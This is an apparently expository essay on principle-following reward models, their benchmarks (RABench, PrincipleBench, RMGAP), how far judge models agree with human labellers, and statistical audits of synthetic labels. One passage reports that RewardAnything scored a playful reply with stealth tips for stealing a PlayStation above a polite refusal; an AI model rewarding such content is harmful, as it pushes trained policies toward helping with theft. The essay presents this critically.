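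The last step can put a response in the wrong place. Suppose all four judges give response A a score of 4, B a 3 and C a 1, but two give response X a 5 and two give it a 2. No three judges agree on whether X is better than A or B, so the sequence is A, B, C and X goes last, even though every judge scored it above C.

They made the training data in a similar way from different prompts. It contains about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, and nobody checked the rankings by hand.

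RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B, a general chat model. Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for the same input and compares them with one another. Here the model writes 20 evaluations of each example, each with its own reasoning, scores and ranking. If evaluation $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{20})}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{20})}, \qquad R_i = 0.15\,R_i^{\text{format}} + 0.85\,R_i^{\text{accuracy}}.$$

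Training makes evaluations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The accuracy reward compares the model's scores and ranking with the reference, and it penalises large mistakes more than small ones. If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses lowers the reward more than swapping the last two. The model also gets partial credit for scores close to the reference. The reasoning has no reference, so the model can use any reasoning that leads to good rankings.

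### RABench scores and ablations

RABench takes its prompts from RewardBench, an older benchmark covering chat, code, maths and safety, but drops that benchmark's responses and labels. Two human annotators checked whether each reference ranking reflected its principle, and Yu and colleagues kept only the rankings both approved. This left 1,002 rankings, or 31,806 pairs. The annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57.

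These two figures give a rough idea of how many rankings failed the check. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, so

$$p_e = \frac{0.89 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx 0.74.$$

If the two annotators approved rankings at the same rate, each approved about 85% and about 79% were approved by both, so roughly one ranking in five would have failed. The rankings that passed are the clearer ones, so RABench is probably easier than a typical set of cases. If the training data had a similar failure rate, about 800 of its 4,000 rankings would have been rejected by at least one person.

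| Model | Pairs ordered correctly (%) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | 0.649 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 | 0.615 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 | 0.601 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, an ordinary reward model | 71.4 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3 | 0.530 |
| Skywork-Reward, an ordinary reward model | 63.0 | 0.261 |

An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4.1 on principles it had not been trained on. The 0.6-point gap between them means little because there are only 50 principles. If a model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across principles, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, however many pairs each principle had.

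The gain of 10.6 points over Qwen3-8B may overstate how much the model's judgement improved. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties it should equal twice the accuracy minus one. GPT-4.1's scores fit this almost exactly. Qwen3-8B's accuracy implies a tau of 0.43, but its reported tau is 0.53, and Gemini's scores have a similar discrepancy. Plausibly, both models sometimes gave incomplete or badly formatted output, which lowered their accuracy but not their tau. A tau of 0.53 corresponds to an accuracy of 76.5%, and measured against that baseline, the gain from training is only about half as large. Reliable formatting is still useful to a developer, but it is much easier to obtain than good judgement about new principles.

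Yu and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version of RewardAnything | Pairs ordered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9 |
| No reward for format | 78.5 |
| Reward only for exact matches | 78.2 |
| No reasoning before the scores | 73.9 |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4 |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3 |

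Supervised training left the model 9 points below the original Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues suggest that it memorised the training data, and they compare this version to SALMON. The comparison is loose because this version imitated written evaluations, unlike SALMON's reward model. A drop this large could also come from a poor training setup, so it is weak evidence against SALMON's approach.

The version without principles scored 67.4%, 14.5 points below the full model, which is good evidence that the full model uses them. However, 67.4% is still far above chance. If a share $s$ of the pairs can be ordered correctly without reading the principle and the model guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)/2$, which gives $s \approx 0.35$. If the full model also gets those pairs right, it must be right on about 72% of the remainder to reach 81.9%. For a company that wants opposite behaviour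 from two products, the 72% is more relevant than the 81.9%.

The ten models that wrote the responses probably explain much of the 35%. They seem to have ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-4.1, and all wrote responses meant to follow the principle. The stronger models would usually follow it better and write better answers, so a reward model could rank many pairs correctly by general quality. RABench would have been harder if it had included excellent responses written for the opposite principle, such as a six-paragraph answer about laptops when the principle is brevity.

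### Where RABench's reference rankings come from

Three of the four judges that produced the reference rankings also appear in the results table. GPT-4.1's score of 82.5% is therefore partly agreement with itself, although Gemini's much lower score suggests that judges do not always score well. RewardAnything learned from the same four judges, so its 81.9% measures how well it reproduces their judgements on new principles, not whether those judgements are right. That may be enough for a company, since the small model is cheaper to run than four large ones.

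A consensus of four judges is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge were wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of the others, three or more would be wrong on less than 3%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models on separate criteria, found that when one of five judges was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong 69% of the time. Judges from different model families agreed about as much as judges from the same family, so choosing judges from four companies may not make their errors independent.

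The two annotators provide some protection, but they only approved or rejected a finished ranking of up to ten responses. A person who would have swapped the third and fourth responses may still approve it. If the annotators had ranked the responses without seeing the judges' consensus, RABench could have measured how far people and judges differ on each principle.

Some principles also don't determine how responses should be ranked. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open-weight judges, without reasoning, on 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted and the rubric did not determine a winner. The judges chose a winner that the rubric did not support in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. When a judge made the same unsupported choice in both response orders, it always chose the response that met more criteria, although the instructions ruled out deciding that way. If RABench's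 judges have a similar bias, they could agree on a ranking that does not follow from the principle, and RewardAnything could learn the bias from them. More reasoning would not fix this, because the developer has to specify which criteria take priority.

The 50 test principles are new but similar to the other 150. The same researchers wrote both sets in the same period, and both fall into the same five categories. RewardAnything's accuracy is nearly the same in each category, between 81.1% and 84.2%. A stricter experiment would train on four categories and test on the fifth, but even that would cover only qualities that a reader can see in a response, such as tone or layout. A principle such as "prefer the answer that gives the right warning for this drug" also requires medical knowledge, and RABench's design doesn't ensure that an 8-billion-parameter model which follows style principles well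 has that knowledge.

One published example shows how literally RewardAnything applies an unfamiliar principle. The principle asks for gentle teasing, and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 1 out of 5 to a polite refusal that suggested legal ways to get one. It gave 5 to a reply that joked about stealth, a distraction and posing as a technician before saying that theft was not ideal. An equally playful reply that refused outright and offered legal alternatives got 4. Yu and colleagues instruct the model to put the principle above general preferences while not endorsing harmful content. In this case the scores mostly followed the principle, so a company writing a principle about tone should include its safety rules in the same text.

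### Human verdicts on seven faults

NVIDIA tested RLBFF, published in September 2025, against labels that came from people. The main reward model starts from Llama 3.3 70B, and its score for a response under a principle $P$ is

$$r(x,y,P) = \log p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,P) - \log p(\text{No}\mid x,y,P),$$

where "Yes" means that the response satisfies the principle. This takes a single token of output and less than a tenth of a second. Wang and colleagues also trained a version from Qwen3-32B that reasons first and takes more than ten seconds.

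To test both, Wang and colleagues obtained unreleased annotations from an earlier NVIDIA project in which people had marked seven faults: incorrect information, missing key information, missed requirements, repetition, irrelevant material, awkward wording and the wrong language. They reworded each fault as a principle, such as "avoidance of repetition". They kept a pair of responses only when all three annotators agreed and exactly one response had the fault. The resulting benchmark, PrincipleBench, has 487 pairs.

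| Model | PrincipleBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RLBFF, single-token version | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 89.7 |
| Bradley–Terry model, same prompts and responses as RLBFF | 89.5 |
| RLBFF, reasoning version | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 73.5 |

The Bradley–Terry model does not take principles as input, yet it came within 2.1 points of the best RLBFF model, a difference of about ten pairs. Most people dislike all seven faults, and a response with one of them is usually worse overall, so a reward model that has learned general quality can do well without being given the principle. By the same calculation as before, about 79% of PrincipleBench can be solved this way. One exception is the principle about answering in the right language, on which the two Nemotron reward models scored only 66.7% and RLBFF's reasoning version scored 100%, though very few of the 487 pairs seem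 to concern it.

PrincipleBench also does not test RLBFF on unseen principles. The pairs are new, but "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance" are the most common words in RLBFF's training principles, and Wang and colleagues quote "avoidance of repetition" as an example from the training data. RewardAnything's score of 73.5% comes closer to measuring transfer, since other people wrote the principles and labelled the responses. This is 8 points below its RABench score, but the two tests count success differently. On PrincipleBench, a model that compares responses directly has to choose correctly in both orders, so it would score 25% by guessing, while a model that scores each response separately would score 50%. RewardAnything is sensitive to order. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult factual and reasoning questions, it was right 77.1% of the time with the better response first, 65.1% with it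 second, and 62.6% in both orders.

The two projects' results differ on whether a reward model should reason before it scores. RewardAnything lost 8 points on RABench without reasoning, while RLBFF's reasoning version did worse on PrincipleBench than every single-token model tested. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models focus on correctness because their earlier training rewarded it, and so give too little weight to repetition or clarity. The two RLBFF versions also differ in base model and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning version did better on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, by 81.4% to 76.3%. The company could therefore use the faster single-token version for tone and length, and the reasoning version for conditions that require working through a problem.

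The wording of a principle may affect accuracy in ways that its meaning doesn't explain. For the other benchmarks, Wang and colleagues gave the reward model a principle meant to describe each type of question. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, they used "ethical compliance", and accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 69.4% under "accuracy of information". The gap is small enough to be chance, but "ethical compliance" is an odd description of a logic puzzle. If someone picked the phrase because it scored well, they needed labelled answers to do so, and a company with a new condition would not have them.

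### The same responses under different requests

Neither benchmark makes the principle decisive in every comparison. To do that, a benchmark has to reuse the same responses and change which one is best. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does this with 1,097 sets of four responses. The responses vary on five scales, including formality, conciseness and technicality, each with five levels. Any two responses in a set differ by at least eight levels in total across the scales. A language model reads all four responses and writes a separate request to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community workshop.

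As with the opposing criteria that Pitis and colleagues paired, a reward model that ignores the request gets exactly half of the pairs right, and it picks the best of four responses a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and configurations. The best results were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on picking the best of four, so all of them missed the best response more than half the time. The leading model on pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on ordinary preference data, so the scores of conventional reward models do depend to some extent on what a prompt asks for.

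Accuracy also depended heavily on the method used to get a score from the model. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on pairs ranged from 43.8% when it scored each response separately to 66.8% with another method. The lowest figure is below chance, probably in part because ties count as errors.

| | RABench | PrincipleBench | RMGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,002 rankings | 487 pairs | 1,097 sets of four |
| What varies | 50 held-out principles | 7 faults | 4 requests per set |
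| Source of the labels | Four models, with a human veto | Three people in agreement | Models, with people inspecting 20% |
| Accuracy on pairs without the principle or request (%) | 67.4 | 89.5 | 50 |
| Best accuracy on pairs (%) | 82.5 | 91.6 | 70.0 |

RMGAP also has weaknesses as evidence about principles. It puts the preference in the user's request, where instructions normally appear, rather than in a separate text from the developer. Models also wrote the requests and did most of the checking. If some requests suit two responses equally well, no reward model could score 100%. *Multi-Crit* (2025) has human labels for conflicting criteria, where one response in a pair can be better on one criterion and worse on another, but it tests judges on prompts that include images. For text, a company would have to build a similar test itself. For each pair of conflicting conditions, it could take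 100 pairs of good responses and have people choose the better response in each pair under each principle in turn.

A test on unseen principles should also try more than one prompt for the judge or reward model. In *PRIMEAPE*, the same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. Yu and colleagues gave every generative model on RABench the system prompt they had designed for RewardAnything. A general model might score a few points higher with a prompt written for it.

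### Principle-following reward models in 2026

A company may not need to train a special reward model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) leaves the judge unmodified and optimises only a meta-rubric, a general text from which the judge writes criteria for each comparison. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, this averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks, 5.1 points above the strongest open reward model that outputs a single score. However, the benchmarks are based on the assumption that everyone wants the same thing from a response, so the result is stronger evidence about judging general quality than about following an unusual condition.

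When a written principle does not transfer, the company can show the reward model a few labelled examples. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that takes example comparisons as input and adjusts its scores without further training. In one test, the researchers reversed a growing share of the examples and measured whether the model's choices on new pairs reversed in the same proportion. The method still requires labels for each condition, but far fewer than 5,000. If 20 examples per condition were enough, 200 conditions would need 4,000 labels in total.

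Researchers have also begun to apply the approach to whole tasks instead of single answers. *AdaPRA* (2026), which describes RewardAnything as the closest earlier work, uses rubrics to assess an agent's steps and the files it produces in data-science projects. It can also revise the rubrics it receives. This can repair a poor principle, but it also means that a developer can't assume the agent was judged by the original text.

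NVIDIA has used principle-following reward models in its own products to steer particular behaviours, while still paying for general human labels. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *RLHF (Stage 3)*, the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super follows the RLBFF method and lets developers guide the model's behaviour on safety and how it describes its own identity. This reward model still learned from human preferences, including recently collected ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) described a newer version that averages the scores from separate rubrics and was also trained on newly collected preferences.

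## Checking synthetic labels against human judgement

A company that uses a judge model to label comparisons needs to know how often people applying the same principle would choose differently, and whether the disagreements follow a pattern. The pattern can matter more than the rate, because two judges can both differ from human labels on 10% of pairs and still produce reward models with opposite biases.

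### Random flips and systematic misreadings

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a judge reproduces their choices but flips each label at random with probability $e$. The label favours A when people favour A and no flip occurs, or when people favour B and a flip does occur:

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. As long as $e$ is below one half, most labels still favour the better response, but by a smaller margin. If 90% of people prefer the two-sentence laptop answer under the brevity principle and the judge flips 20% of its labels, 74% of the labels still favour that answer. The company can compensate for this noise by collecting more labels. It needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many to establish which response people prefer, which is 2.8 times as many at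 a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

A judge can also misapply the principle consistently. Suppose it makes no random errors but treats every safety warning as padding, and a needed warning decides one comparison in ten. This judge agrees with people 90% of the time, as does one that flips 10% of its labels at random. A reward model trained on the randomly flipped labels still rewards needed warnings, but one trained on the first judge's labels penalises them, and extra labels reinforce the penalty. In the formula, $e$ averages 0.1 for both judges, which hides that the first judge's $e$ is 1 on comparisons decided by warnings and 0 on the rest.

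*StoryAlign* (2026) found an error of this kind in reward models for fiction. Existing models were clearly less accurate when a person wrote the better story and a language model wrote the worse one than when language models wrote both. One possible reason is that language models favour text like their own. Training a fiction policy with such a reward model would push the policy away from the writing that people prefer.

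A misreading spreads further when one judge model labels every condition than when 200 human teams label one condition each, because a team's mistake affects only its own condition. A single judge that wrongly marks down warnings would do so in every condition where warnings matter, from customer support to medical dosing.

### How often judges agree with people

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that GPT-4o agreed with people on general preferences 74.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.1%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, though on different data.

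Other studies gave the judge written criteria, as the company would. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a set of behavioural conditions, with nine rules for chatbots, such as not flattering the user and not inventing a personal life. People and Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether a response broke a given rule. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) covers a task that needs expertise, writing research plans. For each of 100 research goals, three from a group of 25 machine-learning experts compared plans that a model wrote before and after training.

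Some verdicts are finer or more subjective. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had a judge classify whether a model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim after a user disputed it. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether suggestions for improving a website were useful. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used a five-point scale to rate how far a response endorsed restricting a right.

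The table gives percentage agreement, with kappa in brackets. The figure for research plans is from GPT-5-Thinking, the best of three judges.

| What the judge decided | Sample | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot break a rule? | 90 responses | 86.7% (0.71) | 88.9% (0.76) |
| The same, 20 responses per rule | 180 responses | 82.2% (0.65) | 86.7% (0.73) |
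| What happened to the disputed claim? | 320 responses, 100 with a second person | 70.9% (0.52) | 69.0% (0.54) |
| Which research plan is better? | 100 pairs | 75.3% (0.44) | All three experts chose the same plan in 33 pairs |
| Is the website suggestion useful? | 43 suggestions | (0.48) | (0.38) alone, (0.72) after debate |
| How far does it endorse the limit? | 100 responses | Two or more points from either person on 4 | 56% (0.43) |

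### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from the number of options. Samway and colleagues' two annotators gave the same score only 56% of the time, but were within one point of each other 95% of the time. When Alnasser and colleagues merged their four categories into two, keeping or dropping the claim, kappa between people rose from 0.54 to 0.67. A preference label has only two options, so a company should compare its judge's agreement with people to results from studies of two-way choices.

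Raw agreement also depends on how lopsided the answers are. On the research plans, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts 73.9% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5-Thinking, but its kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking. On a larger test set, Gemini preferred the trained model's plan 80% of the time. The experts mostly preferred that model too, so Gemini could often match them without telling good plans from bad. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts exactly half the time, and a majority vote of the three judges agreed with them 69.2% of the time, less often than the best judge alone. With 100 goals, GPT-5-Thinking's agreement rate has a margin of error of 9.4 points.

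Agreement between model judges and people varies most with the criterion being judged. In the second study by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 97.5% of the time on whether a chatbot had invented personal details, which a reader can usually check in the text. On flattery, it agreed with people 70% of the time and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so 65% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 90% of the time. To judge flattery, a rater has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved. Each rule was tested on only 20 responses, so these figures are imprecise, but all three models fell well short of the human figure on flattery.

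The judges also agreed with each other fairly well about flattery, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.82 across the whole benchmark. People agreed among themselves too, but their threshold for what counts as flattery differed from the judges'. A company that had all three judges vote would get labels that look certain but that people often reject.

The judge and people can also make different mistakes even when their kappas are similar. On disputed claims, the judge's kappa was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between people. The two people chose the same category for 69 of the 100 responses they both coded, but the judge matched them on only 31 of those 69. That is surprisingly low given its 70.9% agreement on the full sample, so the 100 responses may have been unusually hard. Still, many of the judge's errors were on cases that people found clear. Its agreement with the shared human verdict rose to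 85.2% on the simpler question of whether the model kept or dropped its claim, so most of these errors concerned the degree of revision.

Model judges can also differ from people in strictness. Goel and colleagues had experts and model judges check each plan against a rubric. The judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most experts considered an item unmet, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most experts considered it met, probably because the experts accepted items that a plan had addressed imperfectly. GPT-5-Thinking, the best judge of which plan was better, agreed with the experts on only about 39% of rubric items.

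A judge that is stricter than people may still give good preference labels, because being equally strict towards both responses can leave their order unchanged. If the same judge filtered answers for context distillation, it would reject many that people would have accepted.

### Policies trained on synthetic and human labels

Agreement on labels is only indirect evidence about the trained policy, because some labelling errors average out in training and the policy learns others. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared the policies directly in 2023 experiments. Human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the supervised starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. They preferred the policy trained on human labels to the same starting model 73% and 64% of the time. When raters compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred the one trained on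 AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. In a separate harmlessness test, 88% of that policy's responses were harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also reports that both trained policies wrote longer responses than the starting model, which may have swayed the raters. Both were still preferred to the starting model after the comparison was adjusted for length. Training on human and AI labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

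These results support using synthetic labels to judge broad qualities, such as how good a summary is, but are weaker evidence that the labels work for unusual conditions. The two policies could also behave differently despite a 50% win rate, since one could be better on half the prompts and worse on the rest.

More recent comparisons address only part of the question. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) took its synthetic labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, rather than from a judge reading principles. People compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on 50,000 original labels from HH-RLHF. They preferred the probe-labelled policy when the training method was IPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. They preferred the policy trained on the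 original labels under DPO, a related method that was more sensitive to label noise, though the probe-labelled policy still clearly beat one trained on random labels. The human evaluation was small, but it suggests that the same synthetic labels can be good enough for one training method and too noisy for another.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained model with its base using both judges and people. The majority of four judges preferred the trained model 63.3% of the time and the base 13.3% of the time. The human majority preferred the trained model 50.7% of the time and the base 8.7%. Nearly all of the difference between judges and people comes from ties. Without ties, the trained model won 83% of the judges' comparisons and 85% of the people's. The judges therefore favoured the same model as people did overall, but found differences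 where people saw none. The people were not experts and the sample was small.

A good overall result can hide a loss on one criterion. Goel and colleagues trained their policy on a language model's rubric grades. Experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70.0% of their judgements and said they addressed the stated requirements better in 77.1%. But they considered its plans clearer to carry out in only 43.7% and more feasible in only 36.4%. If the company's principle had been about feasibility, the training would have failed. Human evaluators should therefore judge a policy on each principle separately as well as on overall quality.

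### Auditing one condition

To estimate agreement $a$ to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence, the company needs about

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{d^2}$$

human labels. With $a = 0.8$ and $d = 0.05$, this is 246 labels. An audit could go as follows:

1. Draw pairs at random from those the judge has labelled, including recent responses from the policy.
2. Give people the principle in the judge's exact wording, hide the judge's choice, and ask which response is better under that principle.
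3. Have a second person label some of the same pairs, to measure how well people agree.
4. Compare the judge's error rates across topics, response lengths and other features that might matter.
5. Have a third person read the disagreements and decide whether the judge, the labeller or the principle was at fault.
6. Revise the principle or the judge's instructions, then test the revision on new pairs.

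Step 1 includes recent responses because the policy changes during training. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this shift as one cause of distorted AI feedback.

In step 4, the company can separate random errors from systematic ones. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 49 of the 246 pairs for the customer-service bot. It disagrees on 42 of the 150 pairs where people chose the shorter response (28%), but on only 7 of the 96 where they chose the longer one (7%). If its errors were random, both rates would be about 20%. The 21-point gap is more than four times its standard error, so this judge favours long answers despite the brevity principle.

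A small change to the instructions sometimes helps. GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the website suggestions that Chowdhury and colleagues' experts had rejected as not useful. Adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgements raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. With 43 suggestions, that gain could be due to chance, which is why the last step uses new pairs. Switching to GPT-5.5 raised kappa to 0.59.

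An audit covers only the judge model and rule wording that were tested. Huang and colleagues revised their rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, but other judge models applied the same rules differently. On the rule against needlessly prolonging a conversation, GPT-5.4 found violations in 79.3% of responses and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%. A company that replaces its judge with a newer model has to audit again, even if the newer model is more capable.

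### Auditing 200 conditions

Auditing each of 200 conditions separately would take 49,200 human labels. That is about a twentieth of the million needed to train on human labels alone, but it is still expensive when experts have to do the labelling. Goel and colleagues allowed 45 minutes for each comparison of research plans. At that pace, the audit would take 36,900 hours.

The company can avoid most of this labelling by pooling similar conditions. If it sorts the 200 conditions into 20 groups of ten, such as conditions about length or about medical advice, and audits 246 pairs in each group, it needs 4,920 labels, or about 25 per condition. Each group's average will be accurate to within 5 points, but it can hide one condition on which the judge does badly. If the judge agrees with people 82% of the time on nine conditions and 50% on the tenth, the average is still 79%.

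Twenty-five labels are enough to notice a failure that large. Suppose the company reviews any condition where the judge and people agree on 15 or fewer of the 25. It would catch a condition with true agreement of 50% about 89% of the time. If all 200 conditions really had 80% agreement, it would still flag three or four by chance, and a few hundred more labels would show that these were false alarms. It would usually miss a condition with 70% agreement.

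The riskiest conditions should therefore be checked first, each with its own full sample. A condition is risky if a wrong label could cause harm, or if it requires a judgement that models make badly, such as how much praise is too much. Increasing the sample from 25 labels to 246 for each of ten such conditions takes another 2,210 labels, for a total of 7,130.

For medical dosing, the company mainly needs to know how often the judge prefers an answer that leaves out a necessary warning, so even 80% agreement may be the wrong target. If specialists check 300 random comparisons where the warning matters and find no such error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

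### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

The same human labels can correct statistics that the judge produces. Suppose the company wants to know how often its bot follows the brevity principle, and the judge marks 82% of 10,000 answers as compliant. People then check 246 of those answers, drawn at random. In this sample, the judge marks 80% as compliant and people mark 73%, so the judge overestimates compliance by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from 82% gives a corrected estimate of 75%.

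This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the estimate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the judge's overall rate and $m$ is the number of audited answers. $\hat{Y}_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that answer $j$ complies and 0 if not, and $Y_j$ is the human verdict. With separate random samples for the judge's overall rate and the audit, the estimate is correct on average even if the judge's errors are systematic.

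How much the judge's verdicts help depends on its accuracy. Let $n$ be the number of answers that only the judge checks, $p$ its true average rate, $\theta$ the true human rate and $D$ how often the two disagree. The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D - (p-\theta)^2}{m}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, $p = 0.82$, $\theta = 0.75$ and $m = 246$, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 3.9 points if the judge disagrees with people on 10% of answers. The 246 human labels alone would give a margin of 5.4 points, and the company would need about 467 to match the corrected estimate without the judge. If the judge disagrees on 20% of answers, the corrected estimate's margin is 5.6 points, slightly worse than using the human labels alone.

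*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement called power tuning, which multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is near 0 for a useless judge and near 1 for an accurate one. In the example with 20% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.47, and the margin falls to 4.9 points. With large samples, the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. Very small samples are a problem, and the paper's software does not report judge-based statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. The pooled audit has only slightly more, at 25 labels per condition.

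The correction is valid only if the audited answers resemble the rest. A company that asks people to check only the answers that worry it will probably overestimate the judge's error rate. It also can't apply the 7-point correction from one condition to another where the judge may be too strict.

Correcting the average does not correct the individual labels. The company would know that compliance is nearer 75% than 82%, but not which answers the judge got wrong, and a reward model trained on those labels would still learn the mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses this harder problem by training policies on many AI labels and a small number of human ones. Its experiments simulated the AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the correct labels. More labels would average out random errors anyway, so the experiments do not show whether the method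 would help with a judge that consistently misreads warnings.

### Mistakes in human labels

These calculations all treat the human label as correct, but people make mistakes too. If each person is wrong with probability $h$ and the judge with probability $j$, and their errors are independent, then two people agree with probability $(1-h)^2 + h^2$. A person and the judge agree with probability $(1-h)(1-j) + hj$. In Huang and colleagues' second study, people agreed with each other 86.7% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 7% of the time. The judge agreed with them 82.2% of the time, which implies that it was wrong about 12% of the time, rather than the 18% we would get by treating the human labels as correct. For flattery, the same calculation gives error rates of about 5% for people and 28% for the judge, so the judge's errors do seem to cause most of the disagreement there.

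Another of the nine rules prohibits imitating human speech with filler words or overly casual phrasing. On this rule, the judge agreed with people 82.5% of the time, while people agreed with one another only 75% of the time. More human labels from the same instructions would not settle whether the judge was wrong. The company would first have to define more precisely what counts as too casual.

Discussion can remove some human errors. Chowdhury and colleagues' three experts labelled the website suggestions separately, then discussed their disagreements and changed nine labels, which raised their kappa from 0.38 to 0.72. More than half of the disagreements concerned medium-priority suggestions, where the experts had trouble deciding whether a suggestion was useful enough. The judge's 0.48 is higher than the experts' kappa before discussion but lower than their kappa afterwards, so an audit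 should report whether people labelled alone or after discussion.

People can also be wrong in the same direction, and then a majority vote doesn't help. Huang and colleagues showed seven people pairs of messages, one that a user had sent to a chatbot and one that a model had rewritten, and asked which was real. They were right 29% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Alnasser and colleagues cite evidence that language models flatter and agree with users partly because people prefer agreeable responses. If the company's principle forbids flattery but its labellers choose the response they like better, the audit will count some of the judge's correct labels as errors. Labellers should therefore choose the response that better follows the principle.

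Agreement with human labels can also overstate an AI judge's accuracy. A labeller without medical training and the judge may both prefer a fluent answer that omits a drug interaction, and the audit will count this as a success unless a specialist does the labelling.

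## Steering a policy by changing the principles

An audit measures how often a company's judge agrees with people, but customers interact only with the policy. When the company changes the principles behind the reward, the policy trained on that reward has to change as intended, preferably without other changes.

### Separate policies and conditional policies

The company can train a separate policy for each condition, or it can train one conditional policy that reads the condition in its input. For a separate policy, the objective is the same as in RLHF, except that the reward model also reads the principles $P$. The policy does not read them. The training data is a set of prompts of the kind that the product receives, with no answers and no labels. A conditional policy has a single set of weights $\phi$ and averages over conditions as well:

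$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid P,x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y,P) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid P,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid P,x)}\right].$$

The training data for this policy needs to include the same prompts under different conditions. If the laptop question appeared only with the customer-service bot's condition, the policy could learn to be brief about laptops and ignore the condition. The data also needs many differently worded conditions if the company hopes to add a 201st without more training.

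The experiments with SALMON, RewardAnything and Claude's constitution described below all trained separate policies. They show whether changing the reward changes the policy's behaviour, but not whether one policy can learn 200 conditions without confusing them.

### How far a new principle moves an ideal policy

For a separate policy, the objective has a known best solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r_\theta(x,y,P)/\beta}$ and rescales. If $S$ is the short laptop answer and $L$ the long one, the ideal policy's log odds between them are

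$$\log\frac{\pi^*_P(S\mid x)}{\pi^*_P(L\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(S\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(L\mid x)} + \frac{r_\theta(x,S,P)-r_\theta(x,L,P)}{\beta}.$$

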